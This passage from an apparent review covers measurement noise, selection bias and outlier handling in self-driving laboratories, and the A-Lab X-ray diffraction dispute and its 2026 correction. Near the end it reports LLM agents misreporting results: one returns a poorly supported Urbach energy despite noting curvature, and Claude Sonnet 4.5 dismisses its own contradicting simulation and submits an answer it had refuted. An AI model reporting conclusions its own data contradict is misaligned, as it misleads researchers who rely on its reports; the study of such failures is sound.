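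Using several machines adds another source of bias. Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems*, studied three 3D printers of the same model with close serial numbers. In earlier work they had found variability of up to 3% within one printer and up to 11% between printers. Averaging four replicates on one machine would reduce the 3% to 1.5%, but would not reduce that machine's offset from the others. The printed parts actually differed in weight, so this is an execution error, but it affects the data as a biased scale would. Repeats printed one after another also generally varied more than repeats printed at the same time, so simultaneous replicates can understate the noise over a whole campaign.

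When Schenk and colleagues pooled the data from all three printers, the search did not reliably bring each printer to the target weight. A separate search for each printer got much closer. The researchers warn that differences between instruments "can silently bias Bayesian optimization" if the model leaves them out.

The best evidence on sensor-level faults comes from Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers. Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*, looked for air bubbles in liquid chromatography, a technique that separates a mixture by pumping it through a packed column. A bubble can shift, distort or remove a peak. It also disturbs the pump pressure, so the team trained a classifier on pressure records, starting from an archive of about 25,000 runs.

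On 967 new runs that an expert had labelled, the classifier was right 96% of the time, with an F1 of 0.92. These figures imply that bubbles affected roughly a quarter of the runs. Gusev and colleagues had started from an estimate of about 1%, and they note that bubbles were more common than expected. They also write that more than 90% of the time, a bubble made no appreciable difference to what the laboratory's routine qualification tests measure.

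One of eight instruments had unusually many suspected bubbles, and staff traced the problem to faulty valves in its pump. Replacing the valves lowered the rate of suspected bubbles. Routine tests with known standards run only weekly or monthly and can miss intermittent faults, whereas pressure is recorded on every run.

Some laboratories still rely on a person to notice such problems. *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* describes a robot that spent four days at an X-ray facility. Measurements sometimes began with a bubble in the sample tube or a sample misaligned with the beam, so an operator continuously watched live plots of the data.

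### Why the best of many results is too high

When a laboratory tests many recipes and reports the best one, the winner is usually a good recipe that also benefited from ordinary measurement noise. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that this biases the winner's observed result upward and makes the usual error bars invalid.

Take an extreme case, with 1,000 recipes that all have a true yield of 1.00. The CV is 17% and each recipe has four replicates, so the standard error of each mean is 0.17/√4 = 0.085. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors averages about 3.24 standard errors. The best recipe therefore appears to yield about

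1.00 + 3.24 × 0.085 ≈ 1.28

A laboratory could announce a 28% improvement even if all the recipes perform equally well. The ordinary 95% interval for the winning recipe, 1.28 ± 0.17, excludes the true value of 1.00.

The effect grows slowly with the number of recipes tested. The largest error averages 1.54 standard errors for 10 recipes, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. Adding replicates reduces the effect more than testing fewer recipes does. With 16 replicates per recipe, the recipe with the highest measured yield out of 1,000 would appear to yield 1.14.

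### Shrinkage and retesting

In a real search the recipes do differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true yields have a variance τ² and each measured mean has a squared standard error *s*², the real share of the variance is

*h*² = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

and the corrected estimate is

corrected yield = average of all recipes + *h*² × (measured yield − average of all recipes)

This is called shrinkage because it pulls each result toward the average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses the same factor for AI systems that choose among changes to themselves. It shows that the winner's expected overstatement is (1 − *h*²) times its expected lead over the average, a result that applies equally to recipes.

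If the true yields have a standard deviation of 0.10, *h*² is 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0072), or about 0.58. The measured means then have a standard deviation of 0.131, and the best of 1,000 appears to yield about 1.43. Shrinkage reduces this to 1.25. In the example with identical recipes, τ² and *h*² are zero, so the estimate shrinks to 1.00. A laboratory can estimate τ² from its own data by subtracting *s*² from the variance of the measured means.

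When every recipe has the same number of replicates, shrinkage changes the estimated yields but not their ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, makes the related point that someone who only has to pick an option needs to identify the best one, not estimate its value correctly. When the number of replicates differs between recipes, shrinkage can also change the ranking. With the same numbers as before, a yield of 1.40 from a single well shrinks to 1.10, while 1.35 from four wells shrinks to 1.20, so the second recipe is the better choice.

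The formula assumes that the true yields follow a bell curve, so it would shrink the estimated yield of one exceptional recipe among 999 ordinary ones far too much. It also treats the recipes as a random sample, although a closed loop is designed to test many similar recipes in promising regions.

Retesting needs neither assumption. The winner was selected for its lucky errors in the first test, and fresh samples have new errors that played no part in the selection. In the example with identical recipes, four fresh replicates would average 1.00, with a standard error of 0.085. The laboratory should report the retest alone, because averaging it with the original 1.28 gives 1.14 and keeps half of the bias. If the laboratory retests ten finalists and reports the highest, it makes a new selection. With ten identical recipes, the winner would score about 1.13 and need one more test.

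The samples must be fresh, because rereading the original wells would repeat their dispensing errors. Any error in the old stocks will remain if the new samples are made from them.

A physical test is even more necessary when a model has only predicted that a recipe is best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a theoretical case in which a model is accurate overall and the researchers use separate data to evaluate its choice, yet none of the predicted benefit is real. The model is wrong only where data are sparse, and the search for the highest prediction selects an option from that region.

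### What one bad reading does inside a loop

In a closed loop, a bad reading for one recipe also changes the model's predictions for similar recipes, because the model is built on the assumption that similar recipes give similar results.

A falsely high measurement leads the search to test similar recipes, and their ordinary results gradually correct the model. Gusev and colleagues write that Bayesian optimisation needs several more observations, or several rounds if it works in batches, to recover from a false signal, and in the worst case may not recover. A falsely low measurement can do more lasting damage. If a bubble makes an excellent recipe read zero, the search moves elsewhere and may never collect the data that would reveal the error.

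A falsely high result can also set the target too high for later recipes. One popular rule, expected improvement, scores each untried recipe by how far it is likely to exceed the best result so far. If measurement error has inflated that best result to 1.28, a recipe with a predicted yield of 1.15 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores almost zero, even if no recipe tried so far has a true yield above 1.00.

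#### Failed chemistry or a failed measurement

*La Agente Óptima*, a 2026 paper about an agent that runs chemistry experiments, describes a zero yield with two possible explanations. The system added a run to its model only if the analysis passed and the yield was a finite number. The first experiment met both conditions with a yield of exactly zero. Either the reaction had made no product, or the software had failed to find a clear peak where it expected one. The agent looked at the spectrum, found a strong fluorine signal and proposed a by-product that might explain it. The signal suggests the instrument was working, but the by-product's identity was not confirmed.

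Missing values pose the same problem. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, the search replaced each missing result from a failed film with the worst value. This sensibly steers the search away from conditions that ruin films. But if the film was fine and only the measurement failed, the rule would make a good recipe look like the worst.

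#### A constant error in scale

An automated search tolerates some measurement errors better than others. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) used public data to simulate a microfluidics laboratory, which works with tiny streams of liquid, with readings that were either all 20% too high or all 20% too low. The best strategy that kept updating its model still reached the target in about 3.2 measurements. A model that began with perfect knowledge but never updated needed 7.3 or 5.8, depending on the direction of the error. The target was on the same distorted scale as the readings, so a strategy could reach it without knowing the true value. The error was also constant, so the test is a poor guide to an instrument whose sensitivity changes during a search.

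### Searches that allow for noise

In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (2024), Volk and Abolhasani simulated a search over six variables with three levels of noise. They report that more noise made the search perform worse, and that in many cases a faster laboratory cannot make up for an imprecise one.

Noise-aware optimisation gives the model an estimate of how noisy each result is. The model then doesn't have to fit every data point exactly, and it shrinks noisy results toward the values expected from neighbouring recipes. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, extended expected improvement to noisy data, so that one lucky reading no longer becomes the value new recipes must beat. Their method outperformed existing ones in simulations, and they used it at Facebook to tune a ranking system and server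 software.

*Noise-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Precision Improvement of Micro-Volume Liquid Handling* reports a physical test in which a team adjusted five settings on a dispenser for medical tests to make it as repeatable as possible. They ran five independent batches at each of 33 combinations of settings and gave the model the average coefficient of variation (CV) and its squared standard error for each combination. The best combination had a measured CV of 0.266%. When the team rounded its settings to practical values and tested them independently, the CV was 0.270%, compared with 1.480% for settings chosen by engineers.

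The small gap between 0.266% and 0.270% indicates that luck contributed little to the winning result, which is plausible with 33 candidates, five batches each and a large real effect. The retest used water, while diluted blood serum gave 0.350% and a protein solution gave 0.440%, so the choice of liquid mattered much more than selection bias.

Language-model agents can also investigate noise. Qin and colleagues had a robot mix three food colourings and water to match a target absorbance, with either Bayesian optimisation or Claude Opus 5 choosing each mixture. Claude wrote code to check for drift and for noise shared between wavelengths, and it repeated similar mixtures once it judged that the remaining error was noise. For one target, it then simulated different sampling strategies to look for a slightly better match, but the error didn't fall.

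The agent matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two and failed to match the third in 48. With one run per method and target, luck could explain part of the difference. The Bayesian search also began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent began with five well-chosen ones. The agent needed 11 fewer mixtures for each of the two targets that both methods matched, so the starting design may account for much of that gap, but it is harder to explain the Bayesian search's failure on the third target this way.

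### Outliers and lost discoveries

Most noise-aware methods assume that errors follow a bell curve, under which a reading ten standard deviations off is practically impossible. If such a reading occurs, the model therefore adjusts its predictions to fit it rather than discounting it as an error. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) proves that one sufficiently large error can move a standard model's predictions arbitrarily far from the truth.

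One remedy is to assume that errors follow a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, so that extreme errors are less improbable under the model and have less influence on it. *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) combined this with a second step that classifies readings as outliers. *ODBO* (2022), a method for protein engineering, similarly finds the readings that its model fits worst and then refits without them. However, *Accelerated Materials Discovery through Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization of Real-World Indentation Workflows* (2025), which concerns machines that test materials by pressing a tip into them, notes that heavier-tailed noise models can add many parameters to fit.

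Ezzerg and colleagues reduce the weight of suspicious readings instead of deleting them. Let *r* be the distance between a reading and a reference value, which can be a fixed number or another model's prediction. If *r* is no more than a threshold *L*, the reading has its full weight. Beyond that, the model multiplies the reading's noise variance by

1 + (*r* − *L*)²/*c*²

where *c* sets how quickly trust falls. With *L* = 2 and *c* = 1, both in standard errors, a reading 10 standard errors away has its noise variance multiplied by 65, so it has very little influence.

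The search provably still converges on the best recipe if the number of corrupted readings grows no faster than the fourth root of the number of experiments. Sixteen times as many experiments can therefore include only twice as many bad readings. In simulations, the method tolerated somewhat more. Without bad readings, it has the same guarantees as the standard method. These results come from theory and simulation, not from a physical laboratory.

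The formula can also discount a real discovery, because a discovery looks like an outlier. Among recipes that yield about 1.00 with a standard error of 0.085, a genuine yield of 1.85 is 10 standard errors away and would receive almost no weight. Ezzerg and colleagues recognise that a poor reference value can cause the method to discount good data, and they set the threshold to make this unlikely. A laboratory searching for something unprecedented has the least basis for choosing either the reference value or the threshold.

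Repeating a recipe that gave a suspicious reading is a better safeguard than any formula, and it takes few resources. If the noise is normally distributed, only about three readings in 1,000 fall more than three standard errors from the mean. But a blocked nozzle or a failing lamp could spoil both the original and the repeat, so the repeat should use different wells and, if possible, a different instrument.

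### What laboratories are urged to publish

Volk and Abolhasani propose that every self-driving laboratory report seven things: its degree of autonomy, how long it can run, how many experiments it does per hour, its experimental precision, how much material it uses, the range of conditions it can reach, and how efficiently it finds good results. They define precision as the standard deviation of unbiased replicates of one condition. They recommend running a random condition before each replicate, as in the quantum-dot test, rather than running the replicates in a row, because a real search keeps changing the recipe.

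There is no universal limit for an acceptable coefficient of variation (CV). *Human organoids*, a review of drug screening on miniature tissues, gives a CV below 20% as acceptable and below 10% as optimal. In metabolomics, which measures small molecules in biological samples, many studies use limits of about 15% to 30%, according to *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets*. Whether the noise is low enough for a search depends on the size of the differences between recipes. A CV of 10% is low enough to find a recipe that doubles the yield, but too high to rank recipes that differ by 2% unless the laboratory runs a great many replicates.

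Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) define two measures of search efficiency in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the tested method needs. The enhancement factor is the ratio of the two methods' best results after the same number of experiments. Of the 111 studies they found, only 40% reported a direct effort to benchmark performance. The median acceleration factor was 6.

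Both measures use the best observed value, so the winner's bias affects both. In the example with 1,000 identical recipes, a random search would appear to reach a yield of 1.20 after about 107 recipes on average, although no such recipe exists. Adesiji and colleagues chose observed values because checking a model's predicted best would require extra experiments, which could double the cost of a campaign if done at every step. Retesting each method's final winner once would cost very little.

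Gusev and colleagues complain that lists like these seven metrics overlook whether the experiments ran correctly. A precision figure also excludes bias, so a laboratory with a CV of 2% and a constant error of 11% would look excellent. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) calls for benchmarks that include noise, drift and occasional failures, and for laboratories to release their noise models and logs. The most useful additions would be readings from a standard measured repeatedly throughout the campaign, and a record of how many runs the laboratory discarded and why.

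## Automated reading of instrument data and the A-Lab dispute

Software can misread data that an instrument recorded accurately. The best-known case in a self-driving laboratory is Berkeley's A-Lab, whose robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic solids. In 2023 its developers announced 41 new materials. Chemists in London and Princeton replied that none was new, and a formal correction followed in January 2026. The samples and X-ray measurements were real, and the dispute is over what the measurements show.

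### What a powder pattern shows

A crystal consists of one small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. The atoms form parallel planes, and X-rays that reflect from neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the X-ray wavelength, *d* is the distance between planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. Instruments report 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. A powder contains a huge number of tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so one scan records a peak for every set of planes, each at its own angle.

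In a cubic crystal, three whole numbers *h*, *k* and *l* label each set of planes, and the distance between them is

*d* = *a* / √(*h*² + *k*² + *l*²)

where *a*, the lattice parameter, is the edge length of the unit cell. Take a cell of 4.203 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and the 1.541 Å X-rays from a standard copper source. The planes labelled 100 then reflect at 21.1°, and those labelled 200 at 43.0°.

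Peak positions give the size and shape of the unit cell. Peak heights depend on which atoms sit where, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so swapping them hardly changes the pattern. A mixture's pattern is the sum of its components' patterns, so one component's peaks can hide another's.

### How software fits a model to the pattern

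Rietveld refinement is the standard way to compare a pattern with a proposed structure. A person or a program first supplies a model of each phase, meaning each distinct crystalline substance, that might be in the sample. The software calculates the pattern that these models would produce. It then adjusts quantities such as cell size, particle size, background and the amount of each phase until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

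*R*wp = √[ Σ *w*(*y*measured − *y*calculated)² / Σ *w* *y*measured² ]

The sums run over all points in the scan, *y* is the intensity at each point, and *w* gives more weight to the more precise points.

Refinement tests only the models it is given. If none of them describes the real substance, the software will adjust a wrong model to fit the data as closely as it can. A model with low symmetry has many adjustable quantities, so it can match the data closely even if it is wrong. Because a powder scan reduces a three-dimensional structure to a single curve, several structures can produce the same pattern.

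The misfit score also treats all differences alike. Suppose slightly wrong peak shapes alone would give an *R*wp of 10%, and one small missing peak alone would give 1%. Together they give √(0.10² + 0.01²), or 10.05%. The missing peak hardly affects the score, but it may be the only feature that distinguishes a new compound from a known one. For this reason, Leeman, Liu and colleagues argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that no value of *R*wp is enough to show that a model is even roughly correct. They cite the crystallographer Toby, co-author of the refinement program that A-Lab used, who recommends looking at the two curves and checking that the model makes chemical sense.

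### Ordered and disordered crystals

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same structure, and they can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium share the metal sites at random. Chemists call such a crystal disordered, or a solid solution, and describe each shared site by the fraction of it that each element occupies. In an ordered crystal, each element keeps to its own sites. Ordering often enlarges the unit cell or lowers its symmetry, which can add peaks to the diffraction pattern or change their heights.

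Standard quantum-mechanical calculations work with whole atoms, so they can't easily represent a disordered structure, such as one with a site that is half sodium and half potassium. The Materials Project, a large database of computed materials, lists only ordered structures. An entry can therefore look like an undiscovered compound when chemists have known the disordered version for decades. The difference matters because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

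Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that molecular compounds cause less trouble because a change in a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, one element can partly replace another without changing the structure.

### What A-Lab reported in 2023

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) described the laboratory and reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

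The A-Lab team had chosen targets that the Materials Project predicted to be stable or nearly stable and listed as theoretical because they had no entry in the main database of experimentally determined inorganic structures. The targets could therefore include any ordered compound known only in a disordered form, since the two forms count as different structures.

For each target, A-Lab's software proposed up to five recipes based on published syntheses of similar materials. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the product by weight, A-Lab stopped work on it. Otherwise it looked for a better recipe. A false identification therefore ended the search for the real compound.

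Two programs analyzed each scan. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes the first as a neural network trained separately for each target, on 200 simulated patterns for every candidate phase. The simulations included strain, impurities and other common flaws. To measure confidence, the software made 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and counted how many returned the phase predicted most often.

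If 93 of the 100 versions of the model agree, the confidence is 93%. But all of them were trained on the same list of candidates, so they can confidently misidentify a disordered compound that isn't on the list as its ordered relative.

The second program carried out the Rietveld refinement. Its developers trained it by trial and error with a reward for reducing *R*wp, so it learned to improve the fit, not to check whether the model being fitted was correct. According to Szymanski and colleagues' supplement, the training data were eight patterns from samples of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide. The developers then tested the program on three mixtures of two known substances, and it recovered roughly the right proportions. A-Lab's task was much harder, because the target might not be in the sample and its structure had only been predicted.

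The program could also change a lattice parameter by up to 10% before the software reset it. Some of this freedom was necessary because computed cells tend to be too large. The team's correction for this reduced the average error in cell volume from 4.0% to 1.8%, which still corresponds to an error of about 0.6% in edge length. By comparison, the cells of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide differ in edge length by only 1%.

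### The 2024 critique

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave of University College London criticised the X-ray analysis on social media. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to examine all the claimed materials. This group, Leeman and colleagues, made no samples of their own. They reconstructed the measured patterns from A-Lab's published graphs, which gave them poorer data than the originals. They also say their own fits could be improved.

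They focused on 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and found at least one of four faults in 35 of them:

| Fault | Compounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 | KBaPrWO6 |
| Fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg3NiO4 |
| No evidence for the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 |
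| Compound already in the experimental database | 3 | MgTi4(PO4)6, reported in 1993 |

The counts add up to 53 because many compounds had more than one fault. The third fault is the most instructive because a better fit would not correct it. Of the 18 compounds without a very poor fit, 16 lacked evidence of ordering.

The tin compound in the table belongs to the same family as the pigment Naples yellow. Its predicted ordered structure and its known disordered one have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted A-Lab's data well with the known disordered version and some leftover tin oxide. The X-ray data can't rule out the ordered version, but they don't support it either.

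In other cases, X-ray data could have shown whether the crystal was ordered or disordered. For Mg3MnNi3O8, the peak near 18.4° should be 59% as high as the strongest peak if the crystal is ordered, and 33% if it is disordered. A-Lab's ordered model made this peak much too high. For MgV4Cu3O14, ordering should produce an extra peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

Leeman and colleagues also cite separate experimental evidence on one further compound, Ba6Na2Ta2V2O17. In a preprint, Yamamoto and colleagues worked out its structure and found that its atoms were stacked differently than predicted.

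Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab probably made three compounds as predicted, although the fits for two of them were poor. All three were already in the literature by the time the *Nature* paper appeared, so they concluded that A-Lab had discovered nothing new. That conclusion is a little harsh in the case of CaFe2P2O9, the only compound they found no fault with. Szymanski and colleagues say the paper describing it as a natural mineral came out after they had submitted their own, so A-Lab seems to have predicted and made this compound correctly without a published example to follow.

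### One compound in detail: Mg3NiO4

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure as table salt, and the two mix easily. The Materials Project predicted an ordered compound, Mg3NiO4, in which nickel sits at the corners of a cubic cell and magnesium at the centres of its faces. In a disordered crystal of the same composition, each metal site has a three-quarters chance of holding magnesium and a one-quarter chance of holding nickel.

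The peak labelled 100 distinguishes the two. When X-rays reflect from these planes, the waves from the corner sites and the face sites partly cancel, and those from the oxygen atoms cancel completely. What remains is

*F*100 = *f*corner − *f*face

where *f* is the average scattering power at each kind of site, and the height of the peak is proportional to the square of *F*100. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, so the ordered crystal should show a peak at about 21.1°. In the disordered crystal the two averages are equal and the peak vanishes.

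A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. Szymanski and colleagues claimed the ordered version, but the structure file they published with the fit was for the disordered one.

The size of the unit cell gives a second clue. In many solid solutions, the lattice parameter changes in proportion to the composition, a rule of thumb called Vegard's law. Magnesium oxide has a lattice parameter of 4.214 Å, nickel oxide 4.172 Å and A-Lab's sample 4.203 Å, so the share of nickel is

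(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is very close to the 0.25 in the recipe. Leeman and colleagues call the agreement exact, but the rule isn't that precise. They also list a known sample that is half magnesium and half nickel, with a lattice parameter of 4.189 Å, for which the same calculation gives 59% nickel. The lattice parameter therefore only roughly confirms that the two oxides mixed in the intended proportions. The evidence against ordering comes from the missing peak.

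The two sides now agree on most of these facts. The updated supplement lists a 1992 paper by Feng and Seehra, who had already made the disordered mixture with 25% nickel. According to the supplement, A-Lab's robots failed to make the compound. Staff obtained it later by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it again. In the corrected article, the A-Lab team still counts this as a successful synthesis with human help, because they accept a disordered version of a target. Leeman and colleagues count it as a failure to make the predicted material.

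### Ceder's reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, Ceder presented additional data as confirmation that A-Lab had made the reported compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

The reply included new evidence that the products had the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Such evidence can reveal that an ingredient was lost, but an average over the whole powder doesn't show that the elements are in the same crystal. For K2TiCr(PO4)3, A-Lab's fit left several peaks unexplained, all of which match chromium oxide. Leeman and colleagues could fit the pattern with that oxide and a known phosphate that contains no chromium. Together the two contain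 the same five elements as the target, so a list of the elements present couldn't distinguish the mixture from the target.

In January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski and colleagues. After refining the original X-ray patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, because X-ray data alone couldn't distinguish the target from other known phases. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues also removed a 41st compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, which had been in the training data by mistake. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets.

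According to the correction, "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", but the one-line summary in PubMed Central's copy still credits A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds.

The critique and the correction both use the number 36, but for different sets of compounds:

| | The critique's 36 | The correction's 36 |
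|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Full successes as first reported, before any checking | Reported successes that the new analysis confirmed |
| Two compounds made with human help | Included | Excluded |
| Seven compounds that made up less than half of the product | Excluded | At least three included |
| Zn2Cr3FeO8 | Included | Removed |

Of the 36 compounds in the critique's set, A-Lab made 34 alone and two with human help. Adding the seven partial successes to the 34 gives the original 41. The correction does not mean that all 36 turned out to be right.

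### What the correction settles

The correction largely settles whether the compounds were new. The updated supplement lists earlier work on the same or closely related materials for 38 of the 42 compounds that A-Lab or its staff reported making. The exceptions are CaNi(PO3)4, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6 and Mn7(P2O7)4. Leeman and colleagues had already judged the evidence for all four inadequate. They found the fits for the last three too poor to be meaningful, and CaNi(PO3)4 should have nearly the same pattern as a known nickel phosphate.

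The new analysis also answers part of the criticism of A-Lab's fits. This time the team checked whether known phases other than the target could explain the peaks, and compared the quality of the fits. They say that in all 36 confirmed cases, a satisfactory fit requires the target. This is much stronger evidence than an automated fit chosen only for its low misfit score.

The word "target" now covers both the ordered crystal and a disordered one with the same composition and basic structure. Leeman and colleagues treat the known disordered compound as the main alternative to A-Lab's claim, while Szymanski and colleagues count finding it as success. The two groups could therefore agree on what is in a sample and still disagree about whether the experiment succeeded.

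That definition makes sense for testing whether a recipe gives a material of roughly the intended kind. It is less useful for testing the prediction itself, which specified an ordered structure. If the robots make a disordered crystal, that doesn't show either that the ordered one exists or that it can't exist under other conditions.

The sides may also still disagree about amounts. For Ba2ZrSnO6, Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern with unreacted starting materials and two known compounds. One of the two has the target's composition in disordered form, but makes up only 21% of the sample by weight. The correction counts a synthesis as successful if the fit requires this compound, so the sample might well pass even though most of it is something else. The corrected article acknowledges that many samples contain large amounts of by-products, and suggests that the four-hour heating time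 was too short.

The existing scans are not enough to resolve every case. The second analysis used the same X-ray data as the first and came from the group that made the original claim, although with outside reviewers. Careful fitting can recover information that the automated program missed, but it can't measure a peak below the start of the scan or separate two structures whose patterns are practically the same. Some of these compounds would require another technique, such as neutron diffraction.

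### Testing a claim against known alternatives

Leeman and colleagues trace many of the errors to positive testing, which means looking only for evidence that supports the desired answer. A-Lab tested whether the target could explain the pattern, but they argue that a laboratory must also test whether anything already known could explain it.

Suppose a laboratory heats ingredients containing the elements X, Y and Z to make a new compound, XYZ. Before claiming success, it should try to fit the diffraction pattern with the unreacted ingredients, simpler compounds such as XY and YZ, known compounds with other proportions of the three elements, and likely contaminants. If these explain the data as well as XYZ does, there is no reason to claim a new compound.

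Probability theory shows why the comparison matters:

odds after the scan = odds before × P(pattern if new) / P(pattern if known)

If the new ordered compound and the known disordered one would produce the same pattern, the last fraction is 1, so even a perfect fit doesn't change the odds. If the ordered crystal should show an extra peak that a scan would miss only once in 50 times, and the peak is absent, the fraction is 1/50. Odds of 1 to 1 then become 50 to 1 against the ordered compound, which gives it a probability of about 2%.

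How likely each candidate material was before the scan also matters. The main database of inorganic structures already has roughly 200,000 entries, and many elements readily swap places in a crystal. When a predicted material differs from a known one only in how its atoms are ordered, the known material is a serious candidate from the start.

An automated system can apply this test if it has a complete list of alternatives. For A-Lab's targets, the list must include disordered crystals as well as the database's ordered ones. In 2026, members of the A-Lab team published Dara, a program that evaluates several hypotheses about which phases produced a pattern. When two explanations fit equally well, such a program can report both, and a person or another instrument can then distinguish between them.

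### Software that can decline to answer

Automated analysis can also fail openly, by returning no result. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, October 2026) describes a test of an agent that deals with such failures. The agent reads optical spectra rather than X-ray patterns. The test was computational and used 203 spectra from gallium oxide films that a self-driving laboratory had grown earlier, with no new films or measurements.

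The quantity of interest was the Urbach energy, a measure of optical quality. A semiconductor absorbs light strongly above a certain photon energy, called the band gap. Just below it, absorption fades away in an exponential tail:

ln α = *E*/*E*U + constant

Here α is the absorption, *E* is the photon energy and *E*U is the Urbach energy. A lower *E*U means absorption fades more sharply, which usually indicates a better crystal. An ordinary program fits a straight line to ln α in a narrow range below the band gap. It accepts the line only if there are at least eight data points, the slope is positive and *R*² is at least 0.995. *R*² is the share of the variation that the line explains, so a perfect fit has an *R*² of 1.

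This program returned a value for 183 spectra and failed on the other 20. The agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, then looked at each spectrum in a fresh session. It could accept the program's value, change the fitting settings within fixed limits and run the program again, or report that the spectrum did not support a value. It could not alter the data and could attempt a repair at most three times. The agent accepted all 183 values, obtained values for 16 of the 20 failures and returned no value for the other four.

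Sample 11, one of the four, had a spectrum with broad shoulders instead of a clear absorption edge. The program could still find a short straight section and calculate a band gap from it, but the agent found no exponential tail near the edge and declined to give a value.

Whether the analysis returns a value affects the next experiment. The search that grew these films treated a missing result from a failed film as the worst value. Sample 190 had no value under the original settings, so this rule would score it as the worst film. But the agent recovered an Urbach energy of 146 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) for it, which is better than the 183 meV of a typical film in the paper that the original program handled without trouble.

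Thirteen of the 16 recoveries depended on the agent lowering the required *R*², in some cases to the permitted minimum of 0.989. At that minimum, the line may leave 1.1% of the variation unexplained, more than double the original 0.5%. Several of these fits narrowly missed the original limit and covered a wide range of the spectrum, so relaxing the limit for them seems reasonable.

The result for sample 177 is much less convincing. The agent needed three attempts, and got an Urbach energy of 1,573 meV from nine points spanning 0.072 eV. Over that range, the fitted absorption rises by less than 5%, whereas it would rise by about 48% for the film at 183 meV. A change that small makes it hard to tell an exponential tail from any other gentle slope. The agent noted that wider ranges showed curvature, but returned the number anyway. A search program that received only the number would treat it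 like any other measurement.

Nobody has reported an independent check of the 16 recovered values. Wakabayashi and Ogawa do not compare them with an expert's own fits or with another measurement. The agent did shift the fitting range slightly to test whether each value was stable, and the value usually changed by only a few percent. But neighbouring ranges share most of their data points, so they are bound to give similar answers. Simulated spectra with a known Urbach energy would be a better test because they would show how far the recovered values are from the true ones.

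The test also provides little evidence about errors like A-Lab's, in which an analysis finishes but gives a wrong answer. The agent never rejected a value the program returned, and nobody had planted wrong values among the 183 to see if it would. Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge they have not shown that the agent can catch a completed but physically inappropriate fit.

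## Conclusions that an agent's own data do not support

An agent can produce a correct analysis and still reach a conclusion that contradicts it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra, and it proposed an isopropyl ester. It checked this by simulating the ester's spectrum, which showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester", the agent wrote. It then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

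Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues describe this run in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, an April 2026 study that tried to measure how often such things happen.

### How often agents ignore their own results

The study used eight kinds of task. Four mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required it to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the metal ions in a solution or the wiring of a resistor network. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, fell in between. The microscope was a real instrument, but nearly everything else was computational, including the solution chemistry.

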